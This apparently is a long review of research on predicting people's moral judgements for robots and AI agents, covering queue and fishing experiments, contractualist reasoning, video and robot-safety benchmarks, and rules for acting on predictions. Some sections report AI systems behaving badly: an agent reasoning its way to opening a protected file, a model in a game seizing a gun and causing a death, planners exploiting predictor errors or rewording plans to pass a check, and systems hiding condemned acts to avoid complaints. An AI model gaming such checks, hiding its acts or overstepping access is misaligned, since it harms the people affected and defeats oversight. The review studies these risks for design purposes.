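Here *U(n)* is how well things go for everybody if *n* people do the act, and *nᵢ* is the number who would do it if they felt free to. The number *τ* sets how strongly the difference between the two imagined worlds affects the verdict, and *β* sets which way people lean when there is no difference. Suppose that up to three couriers' questions do no harm (*U* = 0), that more than three stall the queue (*U* = −1), and that *τ* is 3 and *β* is −1. The formula predicts that 73 percent of people will accept the robot's question if only two couriers want to ask, and 12 percent if 20 do.

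The researchers tested the idea with a case where universalization and ordinary weighing of outcomes give different answers. In it, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to, but hold back to protect the lake.

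John's fishing is harmless in both versions, so a model that weighs actual outcomes predicts the same verdict for both. But 76 percent of participants found it acceptable when the others weren't interested, and only 44 percent did when the others were. About 600 people gave usable answers to this story and four similar ones.

Participants might instead have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a local norm against the hook. A further experiment with 250 people tested this by keeping the restraint the same and varying the danger to the fish. When more than five users would wipe out the fish, 51 percent accepted John's use of the hook. When no number of users could do any harm, 93 percent did. In another version, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out, but approval still fell from 71 to 42 percent when the fishermen were interested in the hook. Participants were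 evidently thinking about everyone who used the lake, so a model of their reasoning has to take all of those users into account.

Levine and colleagues excluded between 39 and 50 percent of participants from the main fishing experiments for failing control questions, including one on whether they accepted that nobody else would use the hook. These exclusions were necessary to isolate universalization. But people on a real pavement get no such assurance, so worry that others will actually copy the behaviour probably plays a larger part in their judgements.

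Not everybody universalizes. When each participant judged John at six different levels of interest, 55 percent accepted his act every time, 18 percent rejected it every time, and 27 percent changed their answer. The researchers fitted their formula only to the 27 percent. Approval in this group fell most steeply at the point where harm began, although their answers could have varied in any pattern. The same values of *τ* and *β* also fitted two versions of the story in which harm began at different points.

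A judgement predictor has to represent all three groups. If the people whose judgements varied always accepted the act below the danger point and always rejected it above that point, total approval would fall from 82 to 55 percent. Applying the formula to everyone would predict a much bigger drop, as in the courier example.

### Experiments with queues

Awad and colleagues studied reasons for jumping a queue using 25 short stories set at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom. The stories were about people such as a diabetic who urgently needs sugar, a technician with questions about a broken oven, and a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours. Each of 301 online participants read the stories for one place and said whether going to the front was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the jumper and the people waiting, and how things would go if everyone in that situation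 did the same.

Approval varied by degree from story to story. The researchers take this as evidence that people weren't using a simple rule, even one with an exemption for people who don't want the main service. But a crowd whose members each applied a different rigid rule would also produce intermediate percentages. The ratings are more informative. Ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same correlated most strongly with the verdicts, while the benefit to the jumper had no detectable influence. However, the same people gave both the ratings and the verdicts, so those who disliked a queue-jumper may have rated the consequences worse for that reason.

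*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Tan and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by having a computer work out the consequences. Participants watched videos of a game in which eight characters queue for water. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water, and about 40 people rated how acceptable this was on a scale from −50 to 50.

A planning program then simulated what would happen if all eight characters felt free to leave the line. At every step, each character looked for the shortest path to the water, treating the others as obstacles. The program measured how much total time this saved or wasted compared with everyone staying in line. The participants had to imagine this themselves, whereas those in the fishing experiments were told at what point the fish would die out. A separate group's estimates of how well things would go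 if everyone left the line correlated with the simulation at 0.84.

The researchers predicted the average moral judgement of each map with a weighted sum:

*judgement = b₀ + b₁(universalization) + b₂(total time saved) + b₃(places lost) + b₄(time lost) + b₅(inequality)*

All the terms except universalization describe what happened when the one character left. "Places lost" counts how far others slipped back in the finishing order, "time lost" counts only the delays, and "inequality" is the change in the gap between the first and last to finish. The table shows how well the sum matched people's judgements with every measure included and with one left out.

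| Measures used | Correlation with judgements |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.891 |
| Without time lost | 0.877 |
| Without inequality | 0.872 |
| Without total time saved | 0.854 |
| Without universalization | 0.839 |
| Without places lost | 0.830 |

Without universalization, the model explained 70 percent of the variation instead of 79 percent. In one map, a character slips into a narrow path that already has two others in it. Participants condemned this even though it saves time overall, perhaps because, as the simulation shows, everyone would be worse off if everyone headed for the path. People also seem to have minded being overtaken more than being delayed, which a robot that measured only delay would miss.

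Some of the weights are harder to believe. Taken literally, the positive weight on inequality means that people approved more when leaving the queue widened the gap between the first and last to finish. With five overlapping measures and only 39 maps, the weights probably don't correspond neatly to separate moral concerns. Kwon and colleagues calculated the correlations on the same maps they used to set the weights, so the model may do worse on new maps.

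People cannot be running the full simulation in their heads, because each character's best move depends on everyone else's. *How do People Universalize?* addresses this problem by comparing simulations that vary in how carefully the characters plan and how much they anticipate one another.

### Language models as feature extractors

The planning program needed a map with every well and rock marked, but a robot at a deli has a video feed and perhaps a description in words. A hybrid system would use a language model to turn the description into a few features and an explicit formula to predict people's judgement from them. At the deli, the language model might estimate that five people are waiting, that the question takes 15 seconds, and that 20 couriers come in at lunchtime with similar questions.

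If the robot predicts approval but gets complaints, an engineer can check the estimates and may find that the language model expected two couriers instead of 20. The formula has only a few weights, so a few hundred verdicts might be enough to learn them. The team behind Delphi built a related system, but its language model supplied verdicts on parts of an act instead of facts about it.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more ambitious version as future work. Language models would translate text and images into a formal description of the rules and of each person's interests, and conventional algorithms would then simulate universalization or a negotiation.

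This approach is weak when a feature already contains the judgement it is meant to explain. A language model asked to estimate "how bad it would be if everyone did this" may simply give an estimate that reflects how wrong the act sounds, as participants may have done in the deli scenario. The formula would then fit the judgements well without explaining them. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing measurable features, such as seconds, people and places in the queue.

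Researchers have also tested whether language models can recognise exceptions without a separate formula. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), by Jin and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of cases in which breaking a rule may be permissible. In one story about children queuing for snacks, a girl who has already had her turn drops her cookie and wants to go to the front for another. The models tested are four years old, so their scores are little evidence of how current ones would perform. Levine, Franklin and colleagues have since tested newer models on similar problems while developing a broader theory of how people and machines should choose between ways of reasoning.

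### Resource-rational contractualism

Contractualists judge an act by whether the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. Whether their agreement would make the act right is a separate question. A robot cannot bring everyone affected together to negotiate, so under resource-rational contractualism, it should approximate the agreement they would reach and put more effort into the approximation when the case warrants it.

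*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, sets out a theory that began as an account of human psychology. The theory describes several ways to work out what people would agree to, which take different amounts of effort. Having the real parties negotiate, as a citizens' assembly does, takes the most. Simulating the negotiation with a model of each person's interests takes less. Universalization takes less still, because it replaces the bargaining with the single question of what would happen if everybody were allowed to do the same thing. Following a rule, which the theory treats as a stored result of earlier bargaining, takes the least.

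Levine and colleagues offer one way to make the idea exact. They measure the mutual benefit of an arrangement *x* by multiplying together what each of the *N* people gains from it:

*B(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × ... × Δu_N(x)*

Multiplying favours balanced deals. Gains of 5 and 1 add up to more than gains of 3 and 2.5, but their product is 5 instead of 7.5. The machine then chooses the method of reasoning *m* that gives the largest expected value of

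*B(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)*

where *xₘ* is the arrangement the method leads to and *C* is the cost of using it. Suppose following a rule gives an expected benefit of 3 at a cost of 0.1, and simulating a negotiation gives 4 at a cost of 2. The rule wins by 2.9 to 2. If the benefits at stake are ten times larger, simulation wins by 38 to 29.9.

The formula doesn't fit a single encounter at the deli, where five people each lose 15 seconds and only the robot's side gains. It can also give meaningless results when people lose, because multiplying two people's losses gives a positive number. The customers might still agree to a standing rule that anyone may ask a quick question, because each of them will want to ask one some day.

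Treating a rule as a stored agreement also helps to interpret it. Levine and colleagues give the example of a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car bringing medical staff might be allowed past it, while an ambulance whose driver is paying a social visit might not. A driverless car that inferred the sign's purpose could recognise both cases, though it would also need to know who was in the ambulance and why.

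The researchers wrote 240 test cases about AI agents. In one, an agent needs a protected file on a shared drive and can't reach the research collaborator who owns it. In the "hard" half, breaking a rule would benefit everybody involved, including the person the rule protects. In the "easy" half, it would benefit only the rule-breaker, and only slightly. The researchers tested four language models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, with four prompts. They asked only for a verdict in the first, told the model to apply rules in the second, and told it to simulate a negotiation in the third. In the fourth, they told it to choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

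Nearly every answer to the easy cases was correct. In the hard cases, applying rules took few words but was often inaccurate, while simulating a negotiation took the most words and was almost always correct. The prompt that let the model choose its method was nearly as accurate as negotiation and used fewer words, mainly because the models tended to use rules for the easy cases. This prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest of the four models, the most.

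These results show that a prompt can get a language model to put its effort where it is needed. They don't show that the method predicts human judgement, because the researchers set the correct answers themselves, based on what the affected parties would ideally agree to. The negotiation prompt told the models to look for the solution with the greatest mutual benefit, which is nearly the same criterion. The experiment also included no case in which following the rule gave the right answer and simulating a negotiation gave the wrong one, so it couldn't reveal the most worrying failure, in which an agent reasons its way to the false conclusion that a file's absent owner would have consented.

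### Do models of reasoning generalise better?

The case for modelling reasoning depends on it working in new situations, and there is little evidence that it does. Somebody had to decide that places in a queue matter before a formula could include them. A model built for queues has no feature for the humiliation of having to reverse a wheelchair to let a robot pass, so it would predict that nobody minds. Defenders can reply that a missing feature produces a pattern of errors that an engineer can find and correct, as The Reasonable Crowd did when its rulebook required too much distance from pedestrians. They can also reply that a language model could suggest features the designers had overlooked.

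Critics can also object that 25 stories about queues and 39 maps of one game are a tiny sample of the moral situations people face. Artificial cases like these and the crash dilemmas can still isolate one influence on people's verdicts, as the fishing experiments did. But they can't show how often universalization affects everyday verdicts, or whether a model that includes it would make fewer mistakes in a real setting such as a pavement.

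The queue stories also suggest that a formula that works in one place may fail in another. Awad and colleagues found that people's ratings of the consequences were mostly similar at the airport, the deli and the bathroom, but their verdicts at the airport were clearly different. A formula that correctly predicted verdicts from these ratings at the deli would therefore have gone wrong at the airport. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the reasons for jumping the queue also differed between places.

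A deeper objection is that a model can match people's verdicts without capturing how they reached them. This objection applies to contractualism because other theories can also include the idea that people save effort. For example, a theory in which people aim for the greatest total welfare and use rules as short cuts would predict many of the same judgements. Levine and colleagues accept that researchers who favour a different ideal could adapt their approach.

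Psychologists raised related doubts in June 2026, in commentaries on the original theory. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which way of reasoning people use. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, cite research showing that people imagine negotiations badly, partly because they see them from their own side. If so, a machine that simulated a fair negotiation would predict fairer verdicts than people give. In support of the theory, *Resource-rational moral judgment* reports that varying the stakes in two dilemmas had an effect in the direction the theory predicts. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues treat the commentaries as a reason to revise the theory and as a guide to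 its limits.

The best reply to the objection about matching verdicts is that the fishing experiments also tested what changes those verdicts. They varied only the number of people who would like to use the hook, while John's act stayed harmless, and the verdicts changed as universalization predicts. This is good evidence that some people consider what others would want to do when they judge an act, even if the formula is wrong about the details.

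A robot's designers could also argue that they only need an account of human reasoning that predicts verdicts accurately, even if it isn't the true one. They could test a formula by setting its weights with verdicts from the deli, then predicting verdicts at a pharmacy counter and on a narrow pavement before asking anyone there. They should compare it with a current language model that directly forecasts how people's verdicts will divide. If the language model predicts as well in the new places, the formula may still be worth having because an engineer can inspect it, but there would be reason to doubt that it generalises better.

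## Reading a real scene and acting on the prediction

Most of the predictors described so far start from a description that a person has written. The person who wrote "a delivery robot meets a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement" had already noticed the wheelchair, decided that it mattered, and left out irrelevant details such as the colour of the shopfronts. A robot on a real pavement has to pick out the relevant details itself, from camera images. It must also recognise when it lacks a fact that would change people's verdicts, predict the verdict on each act it could perform, and choose one before the encounter ends. If it did each of these four tasks correctly 90 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right in about 66 percent of encounters.

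### Noticing what matters

Researchers have seldom tested whether a model can pick out the morally important details of a scene. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 66 used fixed cases. Only one required a model to find the relevant details in a raw stream of information. The others used cases where those details already stood out, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 percent of the model's work and then testing it on the last 1 percent.

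The 99 percent is a figure of speech, but a related study tried to measure what such packaging hides. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six language models and members of the public to respond to short moral stories. Each respondent listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people compared the responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

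The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets, and four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a Bradley-Terry score that implies it would win about 58 percent of comparisons with a human answer. The second experiment used 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. No model did significantly better than people at finding those facts, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's win rate against people fell from about 53 percent to about 41 percent.

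These differences are modest, and the human answers were unusually good because the researchers picked the best of several for each story but used each model's first attempt. They did this in both experiments, so it can't explain the drop. Differences between the two sets of stories, or between the mostly North American and mostly British judges, might explain part of the drop. The second experiment was also still easier than a robot's task on a pavement, because the researchers told the models to look for morally relevant features, while a robot isn't told that the next ten seconds of video contain any.

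Tests of whether a model can recognise missing information are even rarer. Snoswell and colleagues found three among the 69 papers, and the clearest example was ClarifyDelphi, a system that learns to ask clarifying questions about social and moral situations. In the study by Kilov and colleagues, four models did better than people when asked what else they would want to know about the published stories, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so again on the new ones. But these models were directly asked for useful questions, while a robot has to realise for itself that it needs to ask and decide whether the answer is worth the delay.

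### From text to video

For *EgoNormia* (2025), Rezaei, Fu and colleagues wrote 1,853 questions about first-person video clips. Each question offers five things the person filming could do next, and a model must pick the most appropriate action and the best justification for it. In one clip a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people.

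The researchers also tried replacing the video with a detailed written description by another model. GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8 to 21.0 percent, only slightly above the 17.7 percent it got with no information about the scene. Captioning a robot's camera feed and passing the caption to a text predictor like Delphi could therefore lose much of the information the predictor needs, although a better captioning model might lose less. But better vision alone would not close the gap with people. When the researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions, they traced over 70 percent of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and under 25 percent to misperception.

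A robot may not need to score 92 percent on this test, because choosing the second most appropriate act counts as wrong even if nobody would condemn it. When the task was to identify every sensible act, the best model scored 62.8 percent from video, and people scored 85.1 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks deal directly with robots. For the first, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether instructions to a robot were undesirable. One instruction tells a recycling robot to ignore a curious child and keep crushing rubbish. The best configuration, which gave a model rules that software had generated from data, agreed with the human labels 84.3 percent of the time. The task is close to predicting moral judgements, because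 "undesirable" covers people's preferences as well as injuries. But the researchers settled each label by a vote, so the benchmark can't test whether a model predicts how opinion divides.

ASIMOV-2.0 is narrower, covering only physical safety. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned hospital injury reports into written scenarios and short generated videos. Three leading models identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3 percent of the time on average. All the model families recognised risks less well in video than in text, with a gap of 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5.

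The benchmark also tested timing, by having models identify the last moment in the videos at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the human raters' on average, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers more than a metre in that time. Smaller, faster models generally did worse across the benchmark, which is a drawback for robotics because those are the models that can run on the robot itself without waiting for a distant server.

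Google DeepMind (2026) has since introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's reasoning model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains on tests of how well the model follows safety instructions and behaves near people, but Google was testing its own model. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, adds that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model under test conditions but does not certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

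### Two rules for action

Once a robot has a prediction for each act, it needs a rule for choosing between them. One option is to subtract a penalty for expected condemnation:

*score(a) = U(a) − λ·p(a)*

Here *U(a)* is how well the act serves the robot's task, *p(a)* is the predicted chance that a person would condemn it, and *λ* is the weight given to condemnation. The robot picks the act with the highest score. Alternatively, the robot can discard every act for which *p(a)* exceeds a limit *L*, then pick whichever remaining act best serves its task. Both rules need a calibrated predictor.

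Suppose the robot on the narrow pavement can continue or wait. Continuing costs it no time and has a 0.7 chance of condemnation, while waiting costs 20 seconds and has a 0.05 chance. If the price is in seconds, the scores are −0.7*λ* for continuing and −20 − 0.05*λ* for waiting. Waiting wins when

*0.65λ > 20*

which means a price above about 31 seconds. The prediction doesn't set that price. Two companies with identical predictors could choose 10 seconds and 60 seconds, and one robot would push on while the other stopped. The price is the delay a company would accept to avoid an act that everybody was certain to condemn, so choosing it means deciding how much other people's disapproval matters. The company has an obvious interest in a low figure.

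Adding a third act changes the answer. If the robot can also reverse to a driveway, which takes 8 seconds and has a 0.15 chance of condemnation, the scores are as follows.

| Act | Delay (seconds) | Chance of condemnation | Score at a price of 10 | Score at 60 | Score at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0.70 | **−7** | −42 | −105 |
| Reverse | 8 | 0.15 | −9.5 | **−17** | −30.5 |
| Wait | 20 | 0.05 | −20.5 | −23 | **−27.5** |

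The robot now continues only if the penalty is below about 15 seconds, and waits only if it is above 120. If a designer had tested the robot with two options and chosen a penalty of 40 seconds, expecting it to wait, it would reverse instead. Under a limit of 0.2, the robot would also reverse, because that is the quickest act it may perform. Under a limit of 0.1 it would wait, so the designer has to justify the choice of limit as well as the penalty.

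The rules differ most when the robot has a lot to gain. Under the penalty rule, a big enough benefit can outweigh the penalty for any act. If waiting took ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, and reversing were impossible, the robot would continue with the penalty set anywhere below about 923 seconds. A limit of 0.2 would stop it however long the wait. That is sensible if the act is dangerous, but less so if the person blocking the way has stopped to chat and would gladly move if asked.

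A limit also fails if every available act exceeds it, which can happen on a kerb ramp in front of moving traffic. The designer then needs a fallback, such as choosing the act that the fewest people would condemn. Neither a limit nor a penalty distinguishes mild irritation from outrage unless the predictor also estimates severity. A designer could use a limit for acts that people would condemn severely and a penalty for bad manners, perhaps with a separate rule that forbids collisions regardless of the predictor's output.

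### When to stop or ask

Under either rule, the robot should stop or ask when its prediction is uncertain. But a prediction of 0.5 can mean that people are evenly split, in which case asking a passer-by adds one more opinion. It can also mean that the robot lacks a fact that would lead most people to the same verdict, in which case it can look for that fact.

Suppose the robot can't reverse, and a bin hides the space beside the wheelchair user. There is a one in four chance that the space is wide enough for her to pass comfortably. If it is, only 10 percent of people would condemn the robot for continuing, and if not, 90 percent would. These combine to the same 0.7 as before. At a price of 60 seconds, the robot does best to wait, at a total cost of 23. If it first spends two seconds moving its camera to see past the bin, it can continue when there is room, at a cost of 6, and wait when there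 isn't. The expected cost is then

*2 + (0.25 × 6) + (0.75 × 23) = 20.75*

The look is worth taking, and would still be if it took up to about four seconds. Calling a supervisor who takes 30 seconds to answer would be worse than simply waiting. A robot that called whenever its prediction was near 0.5 would sometimes delay people longer than the act it was asking about would.

### Tests over a sequence of acts

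A robot that judges each act separately can still behave badly over a whole journey. If it performs ten acts, each with a 0.15 chance of annoying the person it meets, every act stays under a limit of 0.2, but the chance that it annoys at least one person is about 80 percent. Testing therefore also needs to cover sequences of choices.

Only two of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed had agents act in settings where earlier choices affect later ones. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) and the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) both used text-based games. Jiminy Cricket was also the only test in the survey that made a model find the relevant details for itself.

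*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 simulated dilemmas for agents that learn by trial and error. In each, the agent moves around a grid towards a goal while runaway trolleys threaten people, animals or other robots. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses one for every step, and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. For the separate moral score, a designer ranks several norms, and a formula weights them so that even a slight improvement on one norm outweighs perfect compliance with every norm below it.

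In one dilemma, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can flip a switch so that three others die instead, or push one bystander in front of the trolley. The researchers give two norms example weights of 200 and 1, which produce these scores.

| Act | Deaths | Score if "cause no harm by pushing" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
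| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When the norm against pushing ranks first, two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent followed the lower-ranked norms. The designers also chose the norms and their order, and the benchmark doesn't predict how people would judge the agent.

Rosen and colleagues compared five agents, including versions of both rules for action. One agent subtracted a penalty for breaking norms from its reward. Two others were trained, by different methods, to keep the total penalty they could expect over a run within a limit. The table summarises each agent's 14 average scores, which cover different scenarios and rankings of norms.

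| Agent | Mean of the 14 scores | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.91 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Limit, first method (CPO) | 0.74 | 0.470 | 0.906 |
| Random moves | 0.45 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| Limit, second method (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| Task reward only | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.520 |

The agent that pursued only its task did worse than random moves in 12 of the 14 comparisons, so pursuing the goal competently while ignoring norms usually made outcomes worse in these dilemmas. The penalty agent came first in all 14, but this doesn't establish that penalties are better than limits. The two limit agents applied the same rule and scored 0.74 and 0.25, so the training method mattered more than the rule. All the agents that used the moral penalty received it directly from the simulator, whereas a robot would have to use predictions, which contain errors.

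In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a richer setting, the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player controls androids that serve or defy humans. They recorded 680 paths through six chapters and had 12 models from 2024 and 2025 make the androids' decisions, based on screenshots, dialogue and a running memory. Three of the researchers rated the options in 30 key choices for how well each protected humans, obeyed them and preserved the android.

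In one chapter, the android's owner has ordered it to stay still, but a child needs its protection. GLM-4.5V and GPT-4.1 always protected the child, but GPT-4.1 then took the owner's gun and ended up causing his death. GPT-4o mini protected the child only 9.7 percent of the time because it tended to obey the order.

The most useful result for designers comes from a dilemma in which an android can shoot another android to get information that would help protect humans. Li and colleagues gave it to 12 models both as a short text and as a chapter of the game. Nine were significantly less willing to shoot in the game. The other three had hardly ever chosen to shoot in the text, so their rates had little room to fall. GPT-4.1 mini went from always shooting in the text to never shooting in the game. OpenAI's o3 chose to shoot 87 percent of the time in the text, 64 percent with the game's dialogue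 added, 40 percent with images instead, 17.5 percent with both, and never in the full chapter.

The game adds a storyline as well as pictures, so the fall to zero may be a reasonable response to new information. Memories of how players or reviewers discussed the scene may also have contributed, although replacing the characters' names made no consistent difference. Whatever the cause, anyone relying on the text version would have badly mispredicted what most of these models did in the game. The study doesn't show which version led to better conduct, because it didn't compare the models' choices with the judgements of players or anyone else. The researchers rated the shooting as protecting humans, but many people would probably disagree.

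### How a planner finds the predictor's mistakes

A predictor that does well on a random sample of acts can do much worse on the acts a robot chooses. Suppose a robot's planning software generates 1,000 plans, of which people would condemn 50. If the predictor fails to flag 2 percent of those 50, one bad plan passes. A robot that picked at random among the plans that passed would choose the bad one about once in 950 times. But a planner picks the plan that serves its task best, and a bad plan often does so because it saves time while making someone else worse off. The planner may therefore choose the one plan the predictor got wrong, and may do so every time the situation recurs.

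The planner in this example can choose a bad plan just by searching widely and preferring fast plans, even if it has no information that the predictor is wrong. Searching more plans makes the problem worse, because with 100,000 plans of the same kind, 100 bad ones would pass.

A similar problem arises when a robot looks for the act that people are least likely to condemn. If 30 percent of people would condemn each of ten acts, and the predictor's errors typically add or subtract about 10 percentage points, the lowest of the ten predictions will average about 15 percent. With a hundred such acts, the lowest will average about 5 percent, and the robot will choose that act as if almost nobody would condemn it. This happens even with an unbiased predictor, because choosing the lowest prediction here means choosing the act whose condemnation was most underestimated.

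Software agents can also exploit wording. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which researchers reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. If an agent writes its own description of a plan and tries again whenever the predictor objects, it may end up with phrasing that passes even if the plan hasn't improved.

Designers can limit the damage by having separate software write the descriptions, restricting the planner to a short list of plans, and using a cautious estimate, such as the top of the predictor's error range, instead of its best guess. They can also check the chosen plan with a second predictor. If its errors were independent of the first one's, it would catch the bad plan 98 percent of the time, but two predictors trained on the same data will probably make some of the same mistakes. Above all, designers should ask people to judge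 a sample of the plans the robot chose, because the predictor's errors on those plans are the ones that affect people.

### Restraint or concealment

A system that can predict disapproval can use its predictions to avoid acts that people would condemn, or to perform them where people are less likely to find out. Both reduce complaints, so training a system to minimise complaints doesn't favour avoiding the acts over hiding them. The company that runs the system could likewise use good predictions to decide what to change or what to keep quiet about.

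A system can escape the penalty by hiding an act if the penalty counts expected reactions, such as honks and complaints, but not if it counts the verdicts people would give knowing all the relevant facts. Designers should therefore train the predictor on full accounts of what happened, including what the people present could not see. They can also keep the predictor's forecasts away from any part of the system that decides what to report, and record them so that an outside inspector can compare the predicted condemnation with what the system did and disclosed.

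### Vehicles that respond to reasons

A designer could also have the vehicle respond directly to people's reasons for wanting it to behave in a certain way, without predicting their verdicts. Suryana (2026) develops this idea in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology. Meaningful human control is a philosophical standard with two conditions. The system must track the relevant human reasons, and it must be possible to trace responsibility for outcomes to particular people.

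Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles about ethically ambiguous everyday traffic, using the overtaking of a cyclist as a case study. The experts described reasons at several levels, from broad norms to the handling of the car. These reasons often apply at once and change with the context. The dissertation translates them into a form that software can evaluate. A supervisory layer runs alongside the vehicle's existing planning software, so engineers don't have to design a new controller. The layer scores each candidate path by how well it serves the reasons of each person involved, and takes account of the balance between them.

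When a car catches up with a cyclist, a judgement predictor would estimate how many people would condemn overtaking at that moment. A reason-responsive car would instead score each path by how well it satisfies reasons such as the cyclist's wish for space and the passenger's wish to arrive on time. If the car passed too close to the cyclist, an engineer could check whether a reason was missing or had the wrong weight, as with the formula for queues.

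Someone still has to choose the reasons and weights, and experts on automated vehicles may overlook things that matter to cyclists. A planner can also exploit errors in a scoring function, as it can in a predictor. For instance, if the function measures only the gap beside the cyclist, the planner may pick a path that leaves a wide gap and then cuts in sharply ahead.

Suryana also studied whether researchers can measure meaningful human control in practice. In driving simulator experiments, recorded behaviour partly showed whether the car tracked people's reasons in a given encounter, but not who was responsible, so researchers also had to ask the drivers. The judgements of cyclists and other affected people could provide a further check. A company could let the car choose paths by scoring them against a weighted list of reasons, then ask cyclists whether they would condemn the chosen paths.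 If cyclists often condemned a path that scored well, that would suggest that the list is incomplete or the weights are wrong.

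## When people disagree, and when they may be wrong

If a company asks a hundred cyclists whether a car should have overtaken, their answers will differ. Some may have pressed the wrong button or missed an oncoming lorry. Others will have seen everything and disagree about how much risk a driver may impose on someone else to save a few seconds. A judgement predictor can record the split, but the company has to decide what to do about it, and that depends on its cause. The company also has to allow for the possibility that most of the cyclists are wrong.

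### Noise, missing information and moral difference

As in the kidney studies, researchers can estimate noise by asking people the same question twice. Suppose 40 percent of the cyclists call the manoeuvre wrong, and 18 percent change their answer when the company asks again a week later. If each cyclist has a settled view and gives the opposite answer by mistake at a fixed rate, that rate must be 10 percent, since two answers from one person then differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, of the time. The share *s* who really think the manoeuvre wrong satisfies

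*0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.4*

which makes *s* 37.5 percent, so noise has barely changed the split. The company could then show everyone a longer recording in which the lorry is obvious. If 85 percent now call the manoeuvre wrong, missing information explains most of the disagreement. The other 15 percent may have a different view of acceptable risk, though some may still lack a fact that the company hasn't thought to provide.

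Most datasets contain only one answer per person, so researchers rely on statistical models of the annotators. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied such a model to more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 annotators gave to tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. The labels record which moral concerns a text expresses, using categories from moral foundations theory such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity).

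The model assumes that each text has one true label *z* and that each annotator has characteristic error rates. The probability that the true label is *k* is then

*P(z = k | labels) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × ...*

where *π(k)* is how common label *k* is, and *θⱼ(k, yⱼ)* is the chance that annotator *j* gives the answer *yⱼ* when the truth is *k*. Suppose two annotators who are right 70 percent of the time answer "no", one who is right 95 percent of the time answers "yes", and both labels are equally common. The odds in favour of "yes" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.3/0.7)², or about 3.5 to 1, so the one careful annotator outweighs the other two.

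The model estimates annotators' error rates and the true labels together, without prior information about who is careful, so it gives more weight to annotators who agree with the labels it estimates to be true. This is reasonable when the question is whether a tweet mentions loyalty. Skorski and Landowska report that three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators. The language models missed 19.4 percent of moral content on average, compared with 52.7 percent for people, but raised more false alarms (16.1 percent compared with 10.1 percent).

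The assumption of one true label causes trouble when people judge acts. Suppose ten annotators watch recordings of robots stopped on kerb ramps, and the two who use wheelchairs condemn every one while the other eight don't mind. The model would probably infer that the two wheelchair users make a lot of mistakes and discount them on other questions too. Agreement is also hard to interpret. On the Reddit comments, which trained coders had labelled, two annotators gave the same answer about a moral foundation roughly 82 to 92 percent of the time. On the news extracts, which crowdworkers had labelled, the figure was roughly 67 to 72 percent. Training may have reduced carelessness, or it may have taught the coders to share one interpretation. (The texts also differed.)

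Researchers can understand disagreement better if they know who the annotators are. Skorski and Landowska's software can allow for annotators' backgrounds, but they had too little demographic data to use this feature. In *D3CODE* (2024), annotators judged the offensiveness of texts and also responded to 36 statements about moral values. Researchers can then check whether people who disagree about a text also differ in what they value.

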